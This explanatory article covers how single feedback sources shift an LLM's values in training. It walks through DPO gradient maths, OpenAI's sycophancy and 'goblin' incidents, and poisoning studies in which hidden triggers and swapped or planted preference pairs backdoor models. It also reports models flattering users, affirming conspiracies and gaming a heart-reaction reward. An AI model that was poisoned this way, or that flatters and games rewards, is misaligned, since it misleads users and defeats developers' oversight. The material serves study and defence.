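# Limiting how far a single feedback signal can push a model's values during training

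## How feedback changes a model, and what one source can contribute

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It gets most of its knowledge from predicting huge quantities of existing writing. A second and usually smaller round of training, called fine-tuning or post-training, then turns it into an assistant with a recognisable manner and set of priorities. This round uses feedback, which includes worked examples of good answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, and scores from other models. Paid annotators supply some of it, and users supply some by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. After a bad failure, a team may also write a small dataset to keep the failure from happening again.

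A *source* is anything that supplies feedback as a unit, such as a person, an account, a group of annotators, a model that scores answers, or a dataset made after one incident. Its *influence* is how much the trained model would differ if the developer removed or changed its feedback. Developers have good reason to limit any one source's influence, because a source may be dishonest, honest but unrepresentative, or right about one case but wrong about how widely the lesson applies. How to set such a limit depends on how the developer uses feedback to train the model.

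### From examples to a trained policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a model responds before fine-tuning. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a Llama model that has had only its first round of training names George W. Bush, then continues with text about state governors, executive orders and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3, an openly documented fine-tuned model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

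OpenAI established a three-step recipe with its InstructGPT model in 2022. First, the developer trains the model on about 10,000 prompts with good answers, using the same next-word prediction as before, so each example supplies one exact text to imitate. Second, people compare answers. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. The developer uses many such pairs (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts) to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score. Third, the language model writes fresh responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods, makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

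The link between pairs and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for a prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to fit these probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. The formula has a single $r$ and no term for who judged the answers. If seven annotators in ten prefer a blunt answer and three prefer a gentle one, the reward model ends up with a lead of about 0.85 for bluntness and no record that the annotators formed two groups.

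Reinforcement learning then works on the *policy*, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi$ over responses. The usual objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a charge for moving away from the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the model from before this step, and the number $\beta$ sets the price. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures the size of the move. To compute it, one takes responses that the current policy produces, works out how many times more probable each is under the policy than under the reference model, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and averages:

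$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The result is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would almost never produce. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two models changes the number.

A modest majority in the feedback can become near-unanimity in the model if the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is small and training reaches the optimum. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the blunt and the gentle answer were equally probable at the start. At $\beta=1$ they end up at 70 to 30, the same as the annotators' split. At $\beta=0.1$ the ratio becomes $(7/3)^{10}$, which makes the blunt answer almost 4,800 times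 as probable as the gentle one.

Training recipes have grown since InstructGPT. Lambert reports that Tülu 3's training used about a million examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For several 2026 models, developers train nine or more specialist models separately and then distil them into one. A feedback source may therefore enter at more than one stage, or reach the final model only through a specialist, so counting its pairs in one dataset will miss its other contributions.

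### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the optimal policy just described. If that policy is the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then one can read the score back off the policy: $r$ equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a *loss*, a measure of error that training drives down, written in terms of the policy alone:

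$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The loss falls when the policy shifts probability, relative to the reference model, more towards $y_w$ than towards $y_l$. DPO is convenient here because every preference pair acts on the policy directly, and we can calculate how strongly.

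### The pull of one pair

A model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. It can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. Training moves the parameters in small steps in the direction opposite to the arrow. The arrow's direction determines what kind of change a step makes, and its length determines how strong that change is.

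For a real network nobody can write this arrow down in closed form. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use a standard simplification, the log-linear policy. Each response has a fixed list of features $\psi(x,y)$, and the policy's probability for it is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Let $v=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the features of the two responses. The normalising constants cancel, and the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes

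$$z=\beta\,(\theta\cdot v-b)$$

where $b$ is the corresponding log-ratio in the reference model and does not change during training. The loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z)-1$, and the gradient of $z$ with respect to $\theta$ is $\beta v$. The chain rule multiplies the two:

$$g=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,v$$

Since $1-\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1, the length of $g$ is at most $\beta\|v\|$. If the features have length at most 1, which is an assumption of the theory, then $\|v\|$ is at most 2, and the length of $g$ is at most $2\beta$ for any pair, whatever its label.

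Within that ceiling, a pair pulls harder the more the policy disagrees with it. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so $z=0$ and each pair pulls at half its maximum. Later, a pair that the policy agrees with at $z=3$ pulls at 5% of its maximum, and one that it disagrees with at $z=-3$ pulls at 95%. Lambert's statement that DPO gives every pair equal weight is true of the loss, where each pair has one term with the same coefficient, but not of the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without the gradient's weighting. The weighting also gives a source that disagrees with all the others more pull per pair than a source that agrees with them.

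*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that swapping the label on a preference pair shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, whatever the model's parameters are. The vector's length is $\beta\|v\|$, which is at most $2\beta$. To make training settle at a chosen target policy, the swaps must together cancel the gradient $g^\dagger$ that the clean data has at that target, which takes at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ swaps. A target that thousands of honest pairs contradict has a large $g^\dagger$ and therefore requires many swaps. Few swaps may be enough for a target on which the honest pairs provide almost no evidence, but this is only a lower bound, and the actual number also depends on whether the dataset contains pairs whose swaps shift the gradient in the right direction.

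The result does not carry over unchanged to real language models, where the difference between two gradients of log-probabilities replaces the feature difference $v$. This difference varies with the parameters and has no fixed upper limit, which is one reason developers clip gradients (cap their length at a set value).

### Why share of the data is not influence

Even in the log-linear case, the ceiling applies to each pair separately. A source with $n$ pairs can therefore pull the model up to $n$ times as hard as a single pair can, and it comes closer to that maximum the more its pairs pull in the same direction.

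In an idealised dataset where every pair has a gradient of length 1, one source supplies 100 pairs whose gradients all point in the same direction. Their sum has length 100. The other sources supply 10,000 pairs whose gradients point in random directions. These mostly cancel, and the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so it is also about 100. The first source therefore pushes the model about as hard as all the others combined, with only about 1% of the data.

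The large group's pull also does little to oppose the small one. It points in an arbitrary direction, and in a space of many dimensions an arbitrary direction is almost at right angles to any given one. With a thousand dimensions, the part of the large sum that lies along the small source's direction is typically about 3, and it is as likely to help the small source as to oppose it. With a million dimensions, it is about 0.1. Training code usually divides the total by the number of pairs, but that shortens all the arrows by the same factor, so their proportions don't change.

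Real feedback is not random, and a slight lean in the majority changes the outcome. If the 10,000 pairs oppose the small source by an average of just 0.01 each, their combined opposition of 100 cancels its pull. A model's protection therefore depends less on the amount of other data than on whether any of it bears on the point in question. The small source's pull also weakens as the policy comes to satisfy its pairs, because $1-\sigma(z)$ shrinks. Experiments that mix known amounts of false feedback into clean data can test how far this arithmetic holds for actual models.

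Conversely, a source may supply 40% of the pairs and have almost no influence, because the model would learn much the same thing from the other 60% alone.

### Streams, groups and incidents

Developers may want to limit a source for quite different reasons. One concern is a high-volume feedback stream, such as users' ratings or the output of a single reward model, that measures something close to, but not exactly, what the developer wants. For example, ratings reward answers that please users, even when those answers don't help them.

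Annotators who share a background, an employer or a set of instructions tend to make the same judgments, so their feedback pushes the model in the same direction even though no individual stands out. If the group is large, capping each person's influence does not reduce the group's combined influence.

An incident dataset is small, and every pair in it makes the same correction, so it resembles the 100 aligned arrows. The risk is that the model applies the correction too broadly. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently because of the word "kill". He does not blame the training method alone, since the developers' data guidelines and the instructions in the deployed product also contributed. But a hurried correction could have a similar result if it teaches the model to avoid a word instead of an act.

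In all of these cases, feedback can be poisoned or skewed. Feedback is *poisoned* when someone gives or alters it to make the trained model behave as they wish. It is *skewed* when it is sincere but leans one way because of who gives it or what it measures. Both differ from annotators' ordinary mistakes, which tend to scatter and cancel out. The gradients of poisoned and skewed pairs look the same, so the arithmetic is the same for both, but they need different remedies. Poisoned feedback contains nothing worth learning, and the person behind it can study a limit and get around it, for instance by opening more accounts. Skewed feedback usually contains some truth, which a limit strict enough to suppress the lean may also suppress.

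### What counts as a value

For training purposes, a model's *values* are dispositions that show in its behaviour across many contexts. Asking the model about them is a poor way to identify them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' accounts of what they would do with predictions made from other models' measured behaviour, and concluded that the accounts reflect a general idea of how AI assistants behave, with little knowledge of the particular model. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a wider shift in the field from stated preferences to observed choices. Personality tests are doubtful too. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined dozens of models with questionnaires and behavioural tasks, and reached the conclusion stated in its title. Tendencies can still be measured.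 In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), differences in traits such as risk aversion predicted differences in task performance between systems of similar ability.

Testing a model in a single context is not enough to measure its values, however. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models more than 1.2 million either-or choices, sometimes on their own and sometimes as part of a task such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. *EigenBench* (2025) gave five models five different personas and found that the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in their value-alignment scores and the underlying model for 21%. A model's values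 therefore persist to some extent from prompt to prompt, but they depend more on the prompt than on the model.

Results from real use are similar. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) used Claude to label the values that three Claude models expressed in 309,815 conversations. On the four main axes of variation, such as warmth versus rigor, no model's average was more than about a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall mean. Differences of that size are real but easy to miss. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation with 80% reliability takes about 250 conversations from each of two models, and detecting a shift of a twentieth takes over 6,000 from each. A source could therefore shift a model's values by an amount that a short test would miss but that matters over millions of conversations.

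### Where a developer can set a limit

A developer can intervene at five points, most of which correspond to a term in the arithmetic above. During collection, the developer can cap the number of pairs each account may give, which limits the number of arrows. Weighting multiplies each arrow by a factor, so a group that supplies half the data need not have half the pull. A different loss replaces the factor $\beta(1-\sigma(z))$, which can stop the pairs most at odds with the rest of the data from pulling hardest. When several reward models score the same response, the rule for combining their scores determines whether one of them can override the others. Finally, the policy update can include a limit, such as the KL penalty, on how far the model moves overall. This limit restrains an honest majority as much as a poisoner, and if one source supplies most of the pull, most of the remaining movement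 will be in that source's direction.

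## Two cases at OpenAI: user ratings and a personality reward

OpenAI has twice publicly explained how ChatGPT picked up an unintended trait during training. In April 2025 the trait was flattery, and a new reward based on users' ratings was one suspected cause. From late 2025 it was a tendency to mention goblins, which OpenAI traced to a reward for a playful writing style.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

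OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Staff tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them into one model and evaluated that model for launch. The reinforcement learning stage used several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

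The update that reached all users on 25 April changed how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it aimed to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to sycophancy once they were combined. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

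Changes that pass separate tests can still fail together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the total by 0.6 towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.4 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 with both. If the two answers start out equally probable and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy makes the candid answer about 55 times as probable as the flattering one ($e^{4}$) with either change alone, and the flattering answer about 7 times as probable as the candid one ($e^{2}$) with both.

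Other accounts put more of the blame on the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement that OpenAI published first, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". For their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that teams who examined what went into the update found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

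OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also consider sycophantic. If the ratings reward was added only in April, it cannot explain the earlier sycophancy. But the shorter statement describes thumbs ratings as something OpenAI routinely used to shape its models, so it is unclear when ratings began to matter.

### Why the tests did not stop the launch

OpenAI ran three kinds of test relevant to the failure. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares how different users respond to different versions, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that these users were more likely to come back daily. In the third kind of test, experts used the model themselves,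 and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model based on the user data and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test could not have served as an independent check. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward was built from the same kind of signal. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained to earn high ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts ratings. The experts judged the model against the company's written principles for model behaviour, so their doubts provided information that the ratings did not.

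The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight, have volunteers try some models before launch, and announce even subtle updates.

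OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in training its next major model, the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward to discourage it. On an offline test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. A model trained on a sycophancy score would be expected to do well on such a test, so early measurements on live traffic are more persuasive. In those, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

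### Whether ratings favour harmful answers

Research on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, suggests that the lean in ratings is not unique to ChatGPT. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead the user to false beliefs, to moral judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values. Severe cases included Claude confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy against them and writing a user's romantic messages word for word. Such cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

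The researchers sampled 563,612 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025. A Claude model graded each interaction for disempowerment potential on a four-level scale. In a validation set, more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. Overall, 79.8% of the user ratings were positive. The share was higher for interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this held for false beliefs, borrowed judgments and delegated actions.

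The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who had come to believe something false still gave more positive ratings than average. Users who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice gave ratings well below average, and the signs of harm often included regret. Users can give a thumbs down for harm they have noticed, but those who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it.

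This is a correlation, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They analysed each rating against the whole conversation rather than a single answer, and could not know how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who leave ratings are self-selected, and all of them were using one company's product. People who seek reassurance may also just be generous raters. The researchers did find the same pattern in every subject area, which makes it less likely that a few popular topics produced it.

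They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 synthetic prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, they sampled 32 answers and had the reward model choose the best from increasingly large groups. Choosing from larger groups did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The bias in raw ratings therefore need not carry over in full to a reward model trained on broader data. But a reward that is neutral on a question cannot counteract a second reward that favours one side. If the primary reward in the invented example above had been neutral, its 1-point lead for candour would have been zero.

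### The goblins

In the second case, users complained after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar, and staff checked how often it used certain words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company was not especially alarmed until it saw a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

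Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt with instructions to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

The prompt explained part of this. To look for a cause in training, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task without those words, so a difference in subject matter could not explain a difference in score. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. OpenAI did not report the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21 (16 out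 of 21). If the reward were equally likely to favour either kind of response and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would favour the creature words about once in 75 tries.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as goblin mentions rose under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. One possible explanation uses the log-linear policy from the previous section. If a single feature marks any response that mentions a goblin, whatever the prompt, and training raises that feature's weight by $\delta$, the odds of a goblin mention go up by a factor of $e^{\delta}$ under every prompt. Both rates then grow in proportion, though the Nerdy rate stays far higher. A real network is more complicated, and OpenAI concluded only that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training.

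A small part of a reward can be enough for such a transfer. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models could pick up a judge model's preference for a particular animal from the judge's scores. In two of the set-ups, the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which judges with different preferences disagreed, a few per cent of its variance. The preference then no longer passed to the trained model, but training moved the model just as far, so a developer measuring only that distance would have seen no difference.

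### How a reward can outlive its removal

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could keep the habit going:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses happen to contain a particular word, such as "goblin".
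3. Reinforcement learning makes those responses more likely, so the word appears more often in what the model writes during training.
4. The developer reuses some of that writing as example answers for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns by imitation.
5. The model trained on those examples produces the word still more readily.

By the fourth step the preference no longer depends on the reward, because it is now in the examples, which remain after the reward is deleted. Imitation alone would only match the rate at which the word appears in the examples, so step 5 can raise the rate only if the word is more common there than in the model's ordinary responses. That can happen if a reward selects the examples, or if Nerdy responses are mixed in with ordinary ones. Suppose goblins appear in 0.1% of ordinary responses and 7.8% of Nerdy ones, and a tenth of the examples are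 Nerdy responses stored without their prompt. The word then appears in 0.87% of the examples, nearly nine times the ordinary rate.

When staff searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so filtering by word risks removing legitimate examples. OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so in Codex OpenAI fell back on an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures. Because of this timing, the published facts cannot separate the effect of reused examples from any continuing effect of the reward. The loop is a plausible explanation for GPT-5.5's behaviour, but no published experiment isolates it.

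### Warning signs and the missing comparison

In the GPT-4o case, the clearest sign before launch was that the expert testers' assessments conflicted with the user metrics. OpenAI could also have compared the combined model's score on the primary reward with the previous version's, since a drop would suggest that newer signals were displacing that reward. The goblin habit was heavily concentrated under one personality, and OpenAI could have run during training the same-task comparison that exposed the reward. Searching the model's outputs for unusually frequent words before reusing those outputs as examples might have broken the loop.

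None of these signs shows how much influence a source had. Measuring that requires a second training run without the source, or one of the less compute-intensive estimates used in influence audits. OpenAI published no such run for either case, and no reward weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the April sycophancy came from ratings, memory or fresher data, or what weight on the ratings would have been safe. The goblin evidence is stronger because staff directly measured which outputs the reward scored higher, but it doesn't show how often a model trained without that reward would have mentioned goblins.

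Meta has published a similar comparison for a different user signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on one reward, a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a heart. The weights were 0, 0.1 and 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, heart reactions rose by 9.7% at the middle weight and 28% at the highest. Helpfulness fell by 4% at the middle weight and 16% at the highest, according to another reward model.

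The model also learned to say goodbye more often, because users often give a heart as they sign off. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of responses with "bye" rose from 0.72% without the reward to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished, yet it scored best of the three on heart reactions. A word count would easily have exposed the problem. By a standard sample-size calculation, about 2,600 responses from each of two versions are enough to detect a rise from 0.72% to 2.8% while checking 50,000 words at once, so nobody would have needed to suspect "bye" in advance.

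## How much false feedback it takes to change a model

As calculated in the first section, 100 preference pairs that all push a model in the same direction can move it as far as 10,000 that push in random directions. Researchers have tested this kind of claim by mixing known amounts of false feedback into clean data and training a model on the mixture. The amount needed to change the model ranged from about a hundred false examples to half the dataset. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the attacker could change, how the researchers trained the model, and whether they tested it by having it choose between two answers or write its own.

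### Attackers who write the responses

In early experiments, the attacker could write whole training examples. Rando and Tramèr (2023) put a secret word into prompts and labelled harmful answers as better. The trained model was more likely to abandon its safety behaviour when the word appeared. Such a word or phrase is called a *trigger*, and behaviour that depends on one is called a *backdoor*. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) studied a weaker attacker, an annotator who can change only the labels.

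The attack that Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested in *Best-of-Venom* used no trigger. It aimed to make a model mention a company or cause, such as Coca-Cola or Planned Parenthood, in a favourable or unfavourable light. They added 3,500 pairs that rewarded this to a dataset of 349,000 (1%), and 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000 (4.6%). On the smaller dataset, a reward model trained on clean data scored the planted response above the originally preferred one 22% of the time, compared with 88% after poisoning. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 72%, so a developer who checked only that number would not have detected the poisoning.

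The next stage of training amplified the effect. For each prompt, the language model wrote 32 answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one the reward model scored highest. In most of their experiments, one round of this at least doubled the frequency of the planted mentions. The language model had also learned directly from some of the poisoned responses, and the attack was weaker when the two models were trained on separate data.

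The broadest test so far is *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which used DPO to train 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and tried two attacks. In *content injection*, 3% of the pairs had a trigger at the end of the prompt and a preferred response rewritten to mention a target, such as Tesla or Donald Trump. In *alignment deterioration*, 5% of the pairs had the trigger and swapped labels, so the response that was worse on some quality, such as helpfulness, was marked as preferred.

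For content injection, let $f$ be the share of a model's responses that mention the target. Attack success and stealth are

$$\text{AS}=f_{\text{trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}},\qquad \text{SS}=1-\left|f_{\text{no trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}}\right|$$

$f_{\text{clean}}$ comes from a model trained the same way on clean data, and the other two come from the poisoned model. Suppose the clean model mentions Tesla in 0.1% of its responses, and the poisoned model does so in 60.1% with the trigger and 0.6% without it. Attack success is then 60 points and stealth is 99.5%. For alignment deterioration, a reward model's score for the chosen quality replaces the frequency, and attack success is the drop in that score.

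The success of content injection, averaged over four targets, ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Stealth was above 97% in 21 of the 22 models, but it measures only the target behaviour on prompts without the trigger. The attack could do wider damage when the trigger was present. Another language model judged the clean Qwen-1.5-14B's answers more helpful than the dataset's preferred responses 58% of the time. This fell to 26% with the trigger and the planted mentions of Trump.

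Size gave no reliable protection. The table gives average attack success, in points out of 100, for two model families.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32 | 54.0 | 33.5 |
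| Yi-1.5 | 6 | 2.3 | 24.1 |
| Yi-1.5 | 9 | 0.7 | 26.9 |

The larger Qwen models were mostly more vulnerable, while Yi resisted the planted mentions at both sizes. But swapped labels reduced Yi's quality about as much as they did for Qwen models of similar size. A developer who sees one attack fail therefore learns little about whether another would succeed.

Swapped labels matter more for a model's values than planted brand names do. They cut the helpfulness score by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but the honesty score by at most 12. Fu and colleagues conclude that honesty is more resilient, but the reward model they used for scoring may simply be better at detecting unhelpful answers than dishonest ones.

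The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. With 3% of the data poisoned and Tesla as the target, attack success in Llama-3-8B ranged from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers. Trigger phrases that did not fit the rest of the prompt tended to work best. So no single percentage describes how much poisoned data it takes to change a given model.

### How the effect grows and spreads

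Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of $f$ rose roughly in a straight line. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B the fitted line is

$$\ln f = 143\,r-7.41$$

This line gives a mention in 0.06% of responses with no poison, and each further percentage point of poison multiplies the rate by about 4.2. The rate is 0.07% at a poison share of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%. A share of 0.1% therefore barely changes the rate, although the researchers infer that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. A line like this also can't hold for large shares, since the one for Trump in the same model would pass 100% of responses at a share of 2.7%.

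A backdoor can also respond to triggers that were never in the data. In one experiment, researchers added a year to every prompt, 2022 or 2023 for clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 for poisoned ones. Llama-3-8B then scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts dated 2020 to 2023, 27 on those dated 2024 and 2025, 28 on those dated 2026 and 32 on those dated 2027. Searching for the exact phrases in the poisoned data would have missed the 2026 and 2027 triggers.

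Fu and colleagues seem to go too far in presenting this as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once people are using it. The model only had to learn that larger numbers go with worse answers, which doesn't require detecting whether it is in training.

A dialect can also act as a trigger. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models on examples, some of which paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic replies. Poisoning about 40 examples, or 1% of the data, made a one-billion-parameter model markedly more toxic in its replies to prompts in that dialect. Its replies to the same prompts in standard American English changed comparatively little, so a test that used only standard English could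 have missed the harm to users who write in the dialect.

### A user who can only prompt and rate

Ordinary chatbot users cannot write a model's training examples, but they can send prompts and rate the responses thumbs up or thumbs down. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what an attacker could do with only those abilities. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false claim, then gives those responses a thumbs up. The researchers trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, mainly with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of responses to compare.

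In one experiment the false claim was that an invented animal existed. The dataset had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. Before training, the model chose the false statement over the true one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. A model that guessed would choose the false statement half the time, so the 51% result could mean that the model could no longer tell which statement was true, without having come to believe the false one.

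When the researchers instead asked open-ended questions about the animal, or about a false financial headline they had planted in the same way, the model went back to what it had known before. This was true for datasets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of the answers contained the falsehood.

An attacker who could write the responses did far better. When Hillel and colleagues inserted false examples directly, 200 in a dataset of 2,000, the model stated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. Controlling the text had a larger effect than increasing the number of examples tenfold.

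Insecure code was the exception. The researchers used ratings to favour a common coding shortcut that switches off a security check, and with 200 poisoned examples the shortcut appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote. They suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it already does than to overwrite what it knows. If so, values may be more like insecure code than the invented animal, because a model can already flatter or be blunt and feedback only has to change how often it does each.

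### Preferences that seldom reach the output

Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, using the same data. The poisoned choice appeared in 11% of forced-choice tests and 5% of open-ended answers. With KTO, it had appeared in 51% to 65% of forced-choice tests, although they call the two methods' results comparable. Some of the effect survives a change of method, but most of it can disappear.

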